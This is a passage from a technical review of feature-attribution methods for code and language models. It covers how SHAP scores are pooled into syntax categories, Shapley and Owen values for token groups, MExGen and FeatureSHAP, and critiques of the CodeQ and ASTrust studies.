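The two operators in the first example have the strongest individual effects, but their scores add up to 0.02. Someone who sees only the sum or the signed mean could conclude that the operators hardly mattered. The mean of absolute values avoids this error but discards the direction of each effect, so it would also be 0.39 if both operators had made the predicted token less probable.

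A category's score depends on when the analyst takes absolute values. Suppose the operators score +0.40 and −0.10 in one snippet, and −0.40 and +0.10 in another. If the analyst takes the absolute value of each token's score before adding, the category's average total per snippet is 0.50. Taking absolute values after adding up the scores in each snippet gives 0.30, and taking them after averaging the two snippets' totals gives 0.

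Researchers in other fields are explicit about whether they use signed or absolute scores. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both the absolute value of the mean, to play down inputs whose scores change sign between examples, and the mean of absolute values, to find the most active inputs. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) gives a formula that sums either signed or absolute scores within each example, then averages over the examples. But according to *φ-Table* (2025), most global SHAP explanations still rank inputs by size and leave out direction and uncertainty.

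Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested how much information about direction an average loses. They scored internal features of GPT-2 Small instead of tokens. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts these features from the model's activity. For 100 sentences from film reviews, they switched off one feature at a time and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

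For the features active in a given sentence, the SHAP scores from that sentence had a rank correlation of 0.14 with the features' signed effects. Scores averaged over the dataset had a correlation of −0.31, so they tended to get the direction wrong. The averages were no worse at ranking features by the size of their effect, with a correlation of 0.29 compared with 0.20 for the single-sentence scores. Even the single-sentence scores matched GPT-2's behaviour poorly, perhaps partly because they explained a sentiment classifier trained on the features. Still, the contrast suggests that averaged scores can be acceptable for ranking features by strength even when they are misleading about direction.

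Even a mean absolute score of zero does not prove that an input is irrelevant. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function that depends on two inputs, although one of them has a SHAP value of zero at every data point. This is possible because SHAP mixes values from different data points and so evaluates the function on combinations that never occur in the data, where the function's values can hide the dependence.

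Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table before computing the scores, so that the average includes the unusual combinations. They prove that a small average then justifies dropping the input. The proof applies to data with fixed columns. Programs have no such columns, since the fifth token of one function may be unrelated to the fifth token of another, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to syntax categories.

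### A few decisive tokens

A mean can also hide one high score among many low ones. If one of 50 identifiers scores 0.90 and the others score 0, the category has a mean of 0.018 and a median of 0. Five operators scoring 0.05 each would rank higher by both measures. This is realistic in code, where a prediction may depend on one variable out of dozens.

Taking the maximum would find that identifier, but it also favours large categories. When scores are noisy, a category with 50 tokens has more chances of producing an extreme value than one with five.

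Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, show that an input's importance ranking can depend on how its scores are summarized. Their example is a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP value but second by range (the highest score minus the lowest), because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain had a higher mean than weekly working hours (0.73 compared with 0.43), but it was among the three most important inputs for only 20 per cent of people, compared with 34 per cent for working hours. For syntax categories, the same statistic would be the share of predictions in which a category is among the top three.

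Taking the median of a category's scores does not add them together. Khati and colleagues report that the median rationale probability rises from below 0.012 for tokens to between 0.06 and 0.07 for most programming categories, and they interpret this roughly sixfold increase as the collective influence of many weak tokens. But grouping the same values cannot raise every category's median above the overall median. For example, if at least half of the values in every category are 0.05 or more, then at least half of all the values are too. The increase probably comes from a difference in which values entered the two calculations, or in how much weight each value received.

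### Order and position

Mapping tokens to categories discards their order, and none of the six summaries restores it. For example, if a model has to continue `return a - b` and the two names have scores of 0.30 and 0.10, the identifiers' sum is 0.40 whichever name has the higher score.

Losing the tokens' positions can also hide a general pattern in a model's behavior. One model might always copy the most recent name and another the first parameter of the function, and both could get the same score for identifiers. Dividing the category by distance from the predicted token, for example into the last ten tokens and everything earlier, would reveal some of the difference, but it would create more categories with fewer tokens in each.

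### Pooling over a dataset

A global explanation combines many snippets, so the analyst has to decide how much each should count. Suppose nine functions have 20 tokens each and a tenth has 820. If the analyst pools all the tokens, the tenth function supplies 82 per cent of them. If the analyst instead pools pairs of predicted and earlier tokens, as in a rationale matrix, the tenth function supplies more than 99 per cent of the pairs, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the function's length.

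Averaging within each function first gives every function a weight of 10 per cent. That suits a question about typical functions, while pooling suits a question about typical predictions in the dataset. Neither method makes scores from different texts comparable. Van der Linden and colleagues note that the size of an attribution depends partly on how many inputs the explanation covers and on the prediction's value, so a score of 0.20 may not mean the same in a short text as in a long one.

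A rare category's score can also be unreliable because it is based on few tokens. In Khati and colleagues' results for truncated Python functions, exceptions have the highest median probability of any category, 0.187. But the category averaged only about 43 rationale tokens per trial, and in half of the 30 trials it had 16 or fewer. A few unusual snippets could explain its high rank, so its score should appear with the number of tokens and snippets used to calculate it.

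A pattern can even reverse when groups of snippets are pooled, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In the invented table below, each cell gives the number of available tokens that the search selected for a rationale:

| Snippets | Operators | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Short functions with docstrings | 10 of 20 (50%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| Long numerical functions | 18 of 180 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
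| All snippets | 28 of 200 (14%) | 73 of 200 (36.5%) |

The search selected operators at a higher rate than nouns in both short and long functions, but when the functions are pooled, nouns have the higher rate. This happens because most of the nouns come from short functions, where rationales take up a large part of the context, while most of the operators come from long functions, where the search selects few tokens of any kind.

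Correcting the pooled data for base rates does not help, because nouns still get a higher ratio (1.45) than operators (0.55), although operators have the higher ratio within each group. The analyst has to calculate the figures separately for each group or give the groups fixed weights. With equal weights, the selection rates are 30 per cent for operators and 22.5 per cent for nouns. Both methods work only if the analyst has thought of the relevant grouping, such as length, type of prompt or programming style.

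### Comparisons of global summaries

Few researchers have tested which way of pooling best matches a model's behaviour, and the main comparisons concern words in text classification instead of syntax categories. Van der Linden and colleagues pooled LIME scores for two models. One sorted sentences from reviews into positive and negative, and the other assigned posts to 20 internet discussion groups. They compared three summaries:

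- the square root of the sum of a word's absolute scores, which LIME's creators had proposed;
- the average absolute score per occurrence;
- the first score multiplied by a weight that is lower for words whose importance is spread over many classes.

The square root does not change the order of the words, so the first summary ranks them as a plain sum of absolute scores would. The weight in the third summary is 1 − (*H* − *H*min) / (*H*max − *H*min), where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a word's importance is spread over the classes.

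To test the rankings, the team deleted words from every document, starting with the highest-ranked ones, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The root of the sum did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and its highest-ranked words included common words and punctuation. The average did best on the reviews, by a small margin, and the weighted score did best on the discussion groups, where a word can be important for one class and irrelevant to the other 19.

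Four years later, Mor and colleagues found almost the opposite. They trained DeBERTa, a more modern language model, to classify the sentiment of tweets and to detect spam among Amazon reviews, then pooled the model's anchors. The average per occurrence did worst, while the root of the sum did about as well as their own corrected score.

Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the same number of words from every document, choosing its highest-ranked ones. Mor and colleagues deleted only the 20 highest-ranked words overall, so a document that contained none of them stayed the same. An average tends to put rare words at the top, and in their data it selected words such as "mouths", "visited" and "wars". Deleting these changes few documents, however strongly they affect the model's output. The second test therefore favors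 frequent words much more than the first. Neither result shows that one summary is best for all purposes.

Mor and colleagues prefer their corrected score because it produced more useful words, such as "broke" and "waste", instead of "the" and "it". To test some of its top words, they wrote short sentences around them and added these to documents of the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item" lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when "usual" replaced "small". The results support the choice of those words, but the team wrote only eight such sentences and did not run the same test on the words the other summaries selected.

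Okeson and colleagues suggest showing several summaries side by side. They gave seven machine-learning developers the usual ranking by mean absolute value, then added rankings by range, range without outliers, and frequency in the top three. Five developers looked for inputs whose rank changed between the lists and treated these as worth investigating. One of them traced the high rank of capital gain to outliers this way. The developers became less certain that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped, but worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in everyday work.

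## Should a group of tokens be scored as a whole instead?

CodeQ and ASTrust score individual tokens and then combine the scores. The alternative is to treat a group of tokens as a single input, remove or keep all of it at once, and measure how the output changes. The two procedures can give different results because tokens have joint effects, which appear only when several of them change together.

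### Effects that do not add up

Suppose a model can predict the final "b" of `add_numbers` from either of the two earlier occurrences of "b". Removing only one of them changes nothing, but removing both makes the prediction fail. If a failed prediction counts as 1, each token has an effect of 0 on its own, and the two together have an effect of 1.

Adding up the effects of single tokens can also overstate the effect of the group. If a prediction needs both of two tokens, removing either one makes it fail. If each failure counts as 1, their separate effects add up to 2, but removing both together has an effect of only 1.

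The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. SHAP applies it to the inputs of a model. Imagine that the tokens join an empty input one at a time, and that each gets credit for the change in the output when it joins. A token's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For token *j* among *M* tokens, this gives

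φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of tokens that does not contain *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the tokens in *S* are present.

This solves the problem of the two "b"s. Whichever joins first gets the full credit, so each has a value of 1/2, and their values sum to 1.

An output might need three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*. They can be added in six orders, and in each order the last token added gets all the credit. Each token is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3, and *a* and *b* together get 2/3. If *a* and *b* are scored as one unit, there are only two orders. The unit is last in one of them, so it gets 1/2.

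Both calculations are correct, and both divide a total of 1. They differ in whether they divide it among three contributors or two. The table compares the possible answers to the question of how much *a* and *b* matter:

| The output needs | Removed separately, effects added | Removed together | Shapley values added | Shapley value as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
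| *c* and at least one of *a* and *b* | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| *a* and *b* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| at least one of *a* and *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last two rows, *c* has no effect and the two Shapley calculations agree. In the other rows, *a* and *b* interact with a token outside the group, and the sum of their values can be higher or lower than the value of the group scored as a whole.

A sum of Shapley values can also depend on the tokenizer. Suppose a prediction requires every piece of a variable name and one other token. The pieces' values would add up to 2/3 for `sorted_lst`, which is two tokens in Llama 3, and to 3/4 for `sortedLst`, which is three. Either name would get 1/2 if it were scored as a single unit.

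Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that adding up a group's token scores gives the same result as scoring the group as a whole if the model's output is a sum of parts that each depend on a single group and the groups are statistically independent. Code is unlikely to meet either condition. A prediction often depends on a keyword and a name together, and grammar makes the categories depend on each other, for instance when an opening bracket follows a function name. The independence condition is necessary because Jullum and colleagues define *v*(*S*) as the expected output given the inputs in *S*. A method that deletes tokens needs only the condition on the output, though that condition is still strong.

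A sum of token scores therefore shows how the method divided credit among tokens, but not what would happen without the category.

### Shapley values for groups

In groupShapley, Jullum and colleagues apply the formula above to groups instead of single inputs, so an exact calculation takes much less computation. With 50 inputs, the sum for each input has 2⁴⁹ terms, or about 560 trillion, while with five groups the sum for each group has 16.

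The groups must form a partition, meaning that each input belongs to exactly one group. This rules out assigning a token to every construction that contains it. An analyst who wants Shapley values for both loops and the assignments inside them has to run a separate calculation for each or count each token under only one heading.

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping inputs by meaning or by statistical dependence. Dependent inputs share the credit for what they have in common, so each may get a small value that is easy to overlook. The researchers see no gold standard for grouping and recommend trying several groupings. They also warn that a group can hide the contribution of a single input.

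The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, gives each token a score while taking the groups into account. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group join directly after one another. If *a* and *b* form a group and the output needs all three tokens, the order *a*, *c*, *b* is excluded because *c* separates *a* and *b*. Four orders remain. Token *c* is last in two of them and gets 1/2, while *a* and *b* are each last in one and get 1/4. With this method, the scores of the tokens in a group always add up to the group's own Shapley value, which is 1/2 for *a* and *b*. Computing token scores this way takes more runs of the model than computing group scores alone.

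### MExGen: from sentences to words

Even group values become expensive when a text has hundreds of sentences or phrases. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, limit the cost by going into detail only where it seems worthwhile. Their method, MExGen, explains summaries and answers that a model bases on a given text:

1. It divides the text into large units, usually sentences.
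2. It removes one or a few units at a time, reruns the model and gives each unit a score.
3. It splits the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, keeps the other sentences whole, and scores this mixed set again.

If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen measures how much less probable the original output becomes. Otherwise, it compares the wording or meaning of the new output with the original.

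The team tried three scoring methods. Leave-one-out removes one unit at a time. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, removes up to three units at once and fits a linear model to the results, using about five to ten altered texts per unit. L-SHAP, a local version of the Shapley calculation, averages a unit's effect over cases in which up to two of its neighbours are also missing. In all three, the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of units.

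For example, leave-one-out on the phrases of an article with 20 sentences of ten phrases each would need 200 altered texts. MExGen would first need 20, one for each sentence. If it then split the top three sentences into phrases, it would need 47 more for the 17 other sentences and the 30 phrases, for a total of 67.

To test fidelity, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked units until 20 per cent of the tokens were gone, and measured how far the output moved from the original. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a method in the SHAP library that computes Owen values for a hierarchy of text spans. They allowed PartitionSHAP at least as many runs as MExGen. These are four of their eight comparisons. Higher scores are better, but scores can be compared only within a row.

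| Task and model | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSUM), DistilBART | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
| Question answering (SQuAD), Flan-T5-Large | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| Question answering (SQuAD), Llama 3 8B | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight comparisons. The leave-one-out version did nearly as well as the other two even though it ignores joint effects between units, so most of the advantage must come from something else, perhaps from using units that follow sentence and phrase boundaries. Keeping the altered texts close to the original also seems to help, since C-LIME did clearly better than ordinary LIME in the one case where ordinary LIME could be run with the same units and the same number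 of runs.

Joint effects may have mattered for the exception, Flan-UL2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP caught up there because it removes larger parts of the text at once and so can find larger changes in the output.

They also asked models to rank the units. On XSUM, the ranking by Granite 3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM, scored 9.5, compared with 19.0 for L-SHAP. The ranking by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, came close to C-LIME on CNN/Daily Mail, scoring 13.5 against 14.1.

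If two sentences of an article state the same fact, MExGen's step from coarse to fine can miss both. Removing either one alone may have little effect, as with the two "b"s. Both sentences would then get low scores, and MExGen would split neither. The risk is greatest with the larger models, for which the team used only leave-one-out to choose the sentences.

### FeatureSHAP: requirements and statements

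*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes FeatureSHAP, which scores whole requirements in a prompt or whole statements in a program. A splitter divides the input into these units, a modifier deletes some of them, and a comparator measures how similar the model's new output is to the original. FeatureSHAP then estimates a Shapley value for each unit and scales the values so they add up to 1.

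For code summarisation, the splitter uses Tree-sitter to find the function's declaration and its top-level statements. It would divide `add_numbers` into the first line, the docstring and the return statement. These three units have only eight possible subsets, compared with about 69 billion for the function's 36 tokens. But the units can be very coarse, since a function whose body is one long loop has only two.

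When a model has to write code from a description, another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, divides the description into passages such as individual requirements. A program checks that the joined passages reproduce the original text exactly. CodeBLEU compares generated code by wording, syntax and data flow, and BERTScore compares summaries by meaning.

Vitale and colleagues also discuss SyntaxSHAP, a 2024 method that uses a sentence's grammatical structure to decide which tokens to evaluate together. They rule it out for their tasks because it needs a natural-language parser and explains only the next token.

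One test of FeatureSHAP inserted an irrelevant sentence into each input and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. A good method should give the added sentence a score near 0. Some of the added sentences were nonsense, such as a claim about zebras that navigate caves by sonar, and others came from a different task in the same dataset.

One of the baselines bears directly on whether to add token scores. *TokenSHAP* (2024), by Horovicz and Goldshmidt, estimates Shapley values for single tokens from a sample of token sets, and Vitale and colleagues added up its scores within each unit. The 2025 preprint had compared FeatureSHAP only with random scores in the nonsense test. Another baseline was GPT-5-mini, which read the input, the output and the list of units and then assigned scores. The table gives the lowest and highest mean score of the irrelevant sentence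 across four models and two tasks:

| Source of the sentence | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP, added up | GPT-5-mini | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 0.010–0.049 | 0.041–0.102 | not tested | 0.161–0.194 |
| Another task | 0.009–0.035 | 0.049–0.123 | 0.014–0.031 | 0.146–0.190 |

FeatureSHAP had a lower mean than TokenSHAP in all 16 comparisons, but the selection of cases favours FeatureSHAP. Deleting the whole added sentence restores the original input, and the team kept only the cases where this doesn't change the output. Deleting a single word leaves a damaged sentence that can still affect the model, and TokenSHAP may have measured such effects correctly.

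FeatureSHAP's advantage may be entirely built in. Vitale and colleagues write that they used only the "essential" combinations of units. In the cost study, FeatureSHAP evaluated about seven combinations per prompt for code generation, compared with 142 for TokenSHAP, so each method apparently removed its units one at a time. If so, removing the added sentence had no measurable effect by design, and FeatureSHAP would also miss joint effects between units. The paper also mentions exact Shapley values for up to 12 units, which would take as many as 4,096 combinations, so it is unclear which setting produced the scores in the table.

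GPT-5-mini's results are another reason for caution. It never ran the models it was supposed to explain, yet its mean score for irrelevant text was lower than FeatureSHAP's in three of eight comparisons. It could recognise an irrelevant sentence just by reading it, so a low score in this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Vitale and colleagues call low scores for irrelevant text necessary but not sufficient, and they also surveyed practitioners.

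FeatureSHAP's savings are clearer. With GPT-4.1-nano, each explanation of generated code took about 15 seconds and cost $0.002, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 for TokenSHAP. For code summaries, the cost fell from about $0.005 to less than $0.0002. In code generation, FeatureSHAP cut the number of combinations by a factor of 20 but the time by a factor of only 3.4, probably because it also has to split the prompt with a language model and calculate CodeBLEU.

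### What scoring the whole gives up

An analyst who scores units has to choose them before running the model, but one who scores tokens can regroup the scores under different categories without another run. With FeatureSHAP, dividing the prompt differently changes the Shapley calculation itself, even if the model and the prompt stay the same. Vitale and colleagues ran their splitter ten times on each of 1,140 prompts. On average, the most common division appeared in 86 per cent of the runs, but for the least stable prompts it appeared in only 20 per cent.

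Scoring only whole units also leaves no token scores to check the unit scores against. A score of 0.8 for the return statement of `add_numbers` doesn't show whether the model used the plus sign, the two names or all three. MExGen's refinement recovers some of this detail for the highest-scoring units, and the Owen value recovers it for every token.

Another difficulty with syntax categories is that their tokens are scattered. MExGen and FeatureSHAP remove sentences, phrases or statements, which often leaves readable text. Removing all the operators from a program turns `return a + b` into `return a b`. The model may react to this unnatural input in ways that have little to do with operators. Neither paper tests scattered categories, so their results support scoring a statement as a whole more than scoring all operators as a whole.

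For scattered categories, an analyst can calculate both kinds of Shapley value on a sample of predictions. If they differ, as with 2/3 and 1/2, the category interacts with tokens outside it, and a chart of summed scores would misstate its value as a unit. If they agree, the interactions are absent or cancel out, and the procedure that takes less computation is enough for category totals on similar predictions.

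## What have studies of code models concluded from syntax categories?

The boldest claim from CodeQ is that a code model relies on a program's surface patterns and makes little use of its logic. Khati and colleagues base this on codeparrot-small, a Python model with 110 million parameters, which completed each of their four sets of 100 prompts 30 times. ASTrust led to conclusions about which parts of a program are hard for models to predict. Two other teams grouped attributions or similar scores by token type and interpreted their results more favourably.

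### How often each category appears in rationales

Khati and colleagues counted the tokens of each category in the rationales of codeparrot-small. The table gives some of their averages per trial for the first set of prompts, which were truncated functions. Shares are out of all tokens in the programming-language categories.

| Category | Rationale tokens | Share | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
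| Errors | 180,000 | 34% | 0.063 |
| Expressions | 117,000 | 22% | 0.060 |
| Identifiers | 69,300 | 13% | 0.065 |
| Structural | 69,100 | 13% | 0.064 |
| Punctuation | 36,600 | 7% | 0.058 |
| Statements | 26,500 | 5% | 0.066 |
| Conditionals | 328 | 0.06% | 0.070 |
| Loops | 261 | 0.05% | 0.092 |

Loops and conditionals together account for about one in 900 of these tokens. Khati and colleagues conclude that the model has "a global preference for shallow syntactic heuristics" and may not understand the logic of the code it writes.

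The counts in the paper's text don't match those in its table. The text lists about 1.19 million structural tokens, 469,000 statements, 360,000 nouns and 341,000 expressions, and gives no count for errors. A difference in scale, such as adding up the trials instead of averaging them, can't explain the mismatch, because the text's figure is 17 times the table's for structural tokens but only 3 times for expressions. The order also differs. Expressions outnumber statements by more than four to one in the table, but in the text there are fewer expressions than statements. The text may draw on a different run or on other prompts.

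Loops and conditionals are rare in the table, and the text also lists loops among the rarest categories. The claim that structural tokens dominate has less support, because errors and expressions rank well above them in the table.

### What a low count can mean

The counts are not divided by base rates, so they don't show whether the search selected loops and conditionals less often than chance would. Loops and conditionals are also rare in programs. In the large set of Python functions examined in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models* (Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati, 2022), all 35 Python keywords together made up only 8.5 per cent of tokens, and the keywords that open a loop or a condition are a fraction of that.

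Correcting for how common conditionals are among the available tokens could weaken the claim or strengthen it. About one in 1,600 rationale tokens was a conditional. If conditionals make up one in 3,000 of the available tokens, the search selected them more often than chance would. If they make up one in 200, it selected them far less often than chance would, and the claim would have much better support than it has now.

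Even with base rates, the count would say little about logic, because a model can use a loop without using the word `for`:

```
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

To predict the last `price`, a model has to use the fact that the loop gives this name to each item in turn. The identifier `price` in the first line carries this information. If the analysis labels each token by its own role, it will count one use of an identifier and no use of a loop.

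The ranking changes in the table's last column, where loops (0.092) and conditionals (0.070) have higher median probabilities than structural tokens, expressions and punctuation. It is unclear what these probabilities measure, so they don't prove that the model reasons about loops. But an analyst who had started from this column would probably not have concluded that the model prefers surface syntax. The label "shallow" also depends on the grouping, since the table lists structural tokens and statements under "semantic".

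Khati and colleagues acknowledge that following local syntax is a sensible strategy for a model that has to produce valid code. They also cite the fall in entropy after grouping as evidence of real patterns, but entropy measures how evenly the counts are spread, so it cannot make up for the missing base rates. Their conclusion could still be true of codeparrot-small, which solved only 3.8 per cent of the HumanEval problems. That result is better evidence of a weak grasp of program logic than the category counts are.

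### Links between categories

CodeQ also estimates how strongly each source category influences each predicted category. Khati and colleagues report that with code in the prompt, categories mainly influenced themselves, and that the model drew more on meaning when the prompt contained a description. These are some of the links they discuss, along with one they use as an example in their conclusion, from loops to loops:

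| Source and predicted category | Code only | Description and code | Description and signature | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts to asserts | 0.410 | 0.327 | 0.264 | 0.297 |
| Exceptions to punctuation | 0.647 | 0.143 | 0.223 | 0.196 |
| Asserts to exceptions | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.490 |
| Loops to loops | 0.069 | 0.033 | 0.072 | 0.077 |
| Nouns to object-oriented code | 0.138 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.185 |
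| Nouns to Boolean values | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.111 | 0.167 |

An assert statement stops a program if a condition is false. The Boolean values are true and false. Object-oriented code defines and uses classes.

The paper reports how strongly ten syntax categories influence one another. When the prompt contains only code, asserts and punctuation are the only two that influence their own category most. Loops influence return statements (0.254) far more than other loops. Predicted loop tokens depend slightly more on punctuation, functional programming and nouns than on loops.

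The strongest link with these prompts, from exceptions to punctuation, is based on very little data. Exceptions had a median of 16 rationale tokens per trial. With the other prompts, the link falls to between 0.143 and 0.223. It may simply reflect Python's grammar, which requires a colon after the keyword `try`, and a few such cases could produce a high average. In the same ten-by-ten table, 32 of the 100 links are exactly zero, and none of these start from punctuation or nouns, the two largest categories. Many of them are probably zero because the combination hardly occurred.

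The link from asserts to exceptions needs the same caution. Khati and colleagues call it a high-level semantic link, and it appears when the prompt is only a description. The model then writes all the code, so a few completions containing both an assert and an exception could account for the link. The paper reports token counts only for the code-only prompts, where asserts and exceptions were both rare.

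The influence of nouns doesn't grow steadily as descriptions are added to the prompt either. The link between nouns and object-oriented code is strongest with the description alone, as Khati and colleagues say, but it almost disappears when the prompt combines a description with a signature or partial code. Their account fits the link between nouns and Boolean values better.

A broader problem is that the values seem to depend more on what the model predicts than on what it uses. With code-only prompts, punctuation and nouns have nearly the same influence on several targets:

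| Source | On loops | On Boolean values | On punctuation | On nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.088 | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.037 |
| Nouns | 0.070 | 0.102 | 0.132 | 0.043 |

Across all four sets of prompts, no category's influence on nouns exceeds 0.061, while 39 of the 40 values for influence on punctuation do. This would be expected if each value is the probability of the predicted token when the source token joined the rationale. A comma or a colon is usually easier to predict than a noun, so every source seems to influence punctuation strongly. Khati and colleagues treat the steady influence of punctuation as a sign that the model relies on uninformative input, but by the same measure nouns would be about equally uninformative.

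### Tests for Java methods

For the second task, Khati and colleagues trained BART-large, a general language model, to write tests for Java methods and analysed 1,000 samples in 30 trials. The method under test had the largest average influence (0.5), followed by its signature (0.22) and the class (0.14). This is plausible because a test has to call the method and check what it does.

The results by syntax category are harder to interpret. Most categories in the source file were most strongly linked to the same category in the test. Tests repeat names, types and calls from the code they check, so copying could produce much of this pattern. Asserts and other test-specific code drew on data types, operators, conditionals and existing test code. Yet Khati and colleagues say in their discussion that the model wrote assertions without relying on loops and conditionals.

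A separate analysis covered only the influence of earlier parts of a test on later ones. There was one strong link, from object-oriented code to declarations (0.9), and almost no others. This may again be due to Java, where many test methods open with fixed sequences such as `public void`.

The average test also shrank, for unexplained reasons, from 83 tokens to about 47 by the thirtieth trial. Independent repetitions of the same experiment should vary around a stable average, so the later trials may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

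Khati and colleagues acknowledge that categorising tokens differently could change the results. They chose two fairly small models because CodeQ requires further training and many runs, and they describe these models as platforms for demonstrating the method. On that view, the experiments mainly show that CodeQ can produce category scores for two kinds of model. But they conclude that large language models in general use complex, adaptive reasoning strategies.

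### Which code do models predict with confidence?

In a 2024 study, Palacio and colleagues applied ASTrust to 12 openly available models with 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The test code came from changes made in 2022 to 200 popular Python projects on GitHub. The models were unlikely to have seen it, because their training data ended in 2021. ASTrust recorded the probability that each model gave to the tokens developers had written.

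The table shows results for four of the models. GPT-Neo was trained mainly on English text, and CodeParrot on Python. CodeGen-Mono was trained first on English, then on several programming languages, and finally on Python.

| Category | GPT-Neo 125M | GPT-Neo 2.7B | CodeParrot 110M | CodeGen-Mono 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Testing | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
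| Decisions | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Scope (such as brackets) | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Data structures | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Functional programming | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Operators | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Exceptions | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Data types | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Natural language | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Palacio and colleagues set 0.6 as the threshold for a confident prediction. All 12 models reached it for iterations, the category that contains loops. Natural language scored lowest in 11 models and tied for lowest in the other. The only two models to exceed the threshold for natural language were CodeGen-Mono 2B and a CodeGen model of the same size trained on several programming languages, which scored 0.65.

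The authors infer that models struggle to learn natural language inside code. They suggest that the prompts gave too little context or that the training data contained too few examples, but they tested neither explanation. The category also includes identifiers, which a programmer can choose almost freely. In `for price in`, the grammar leaves very few options after `for price`, but the loop variable could just as well have been `cost` or `p`. Even a model that understood the program perfectly would give a lower probability to the name than to `in`. The low score may therefore reflect the number of reasonable choices rather than a weakness of the model.

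High confidence in loops is ambiguous for a similar reason. The smallest GPT-Neo model, which is the weakest model and learned mainly from English, has by far its highest confidence in the iterations category. In CodeGen-Mono, the strongest model overall, iterations rank eighth of ten categories. The GPT-Neo model's high confidence therefore probably doesn't mean that it understands loops better than other syntax.

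Palacio and colleagues also find that larger models predict syntax categories better. Within the CodeGen family, models with 2 billion parameters had an average confidence 0.10 or 0.11 higher than models with 350 million parameters trained on the same kind of data. Training data had a larger effect. The 2-billion-parameter models averaged 0.65 after training mainly on English, 0.79 after training on several programming languages, and 0.84 after further training on Python. However, the detailed comparison of categories is between the smallest GPT-Neo and CodeGen-Mono 2B, which differ in size, design and training data, so the gains in particular categories can't be attributed to size alone.

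The most confident model, CodeGen-Mono 2B, also did not write the code closest to the original. It scored 0.181 on CodeBLEU, while the much smaller CodeParrot scored 0.194 with an average confidence of only 0.61. Category confidence measures how well a model predicts the next token of existing code, but when a model writes a longer completion by itself, one early choice can lead it away from the original program.

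### The causal analysis of learning error

To check that ASTrust's scores reflect what models learn, Palacio and colleagues estimated how the probability of 14 syntax elements affects a model's loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a snippet. In its usual form, for a snippet of *n* tokens, it is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(token *i*).

They drew up a causal diagram with the probability of a syntax element as the cause, the loss as the effect, and four confounders, which are factors that influence both. The confounders were the snippet's length, the number of nodes in its syntax tree, the number of levels in the tree, and its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. The analysis then estimated how the loss would change if the element's probability rose while these factors stayed the same. A negative number means that better prediction of the element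 goes with a lower loss:

| Syntax element | GPT-Neo 125M | CodeGen-Mono 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | −1.78 | −2.89 |
| Closing parenthesis | −0.85 | −1.49 |
| String | −0.36 | −0.55 |
| `if` statement | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| `for` statement | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Comparison operator | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| `lambda` (a small unnamed function) | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Palacio and colleagues conclude that identifiers have the greatest effect on learning error and that ASTrust captures how models learn syntax. But the loss is calculated from the same probabilities that they treat as its causes. Suppose a snippet has four identifiers, each with a probability of 0.5, and six other tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. The loss is 0.34. If the identifiers' probability rises to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.15. This link follows from arithmetic, so no experiment is needed to establish it, and it would hold for any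 set of categories, including random ones.

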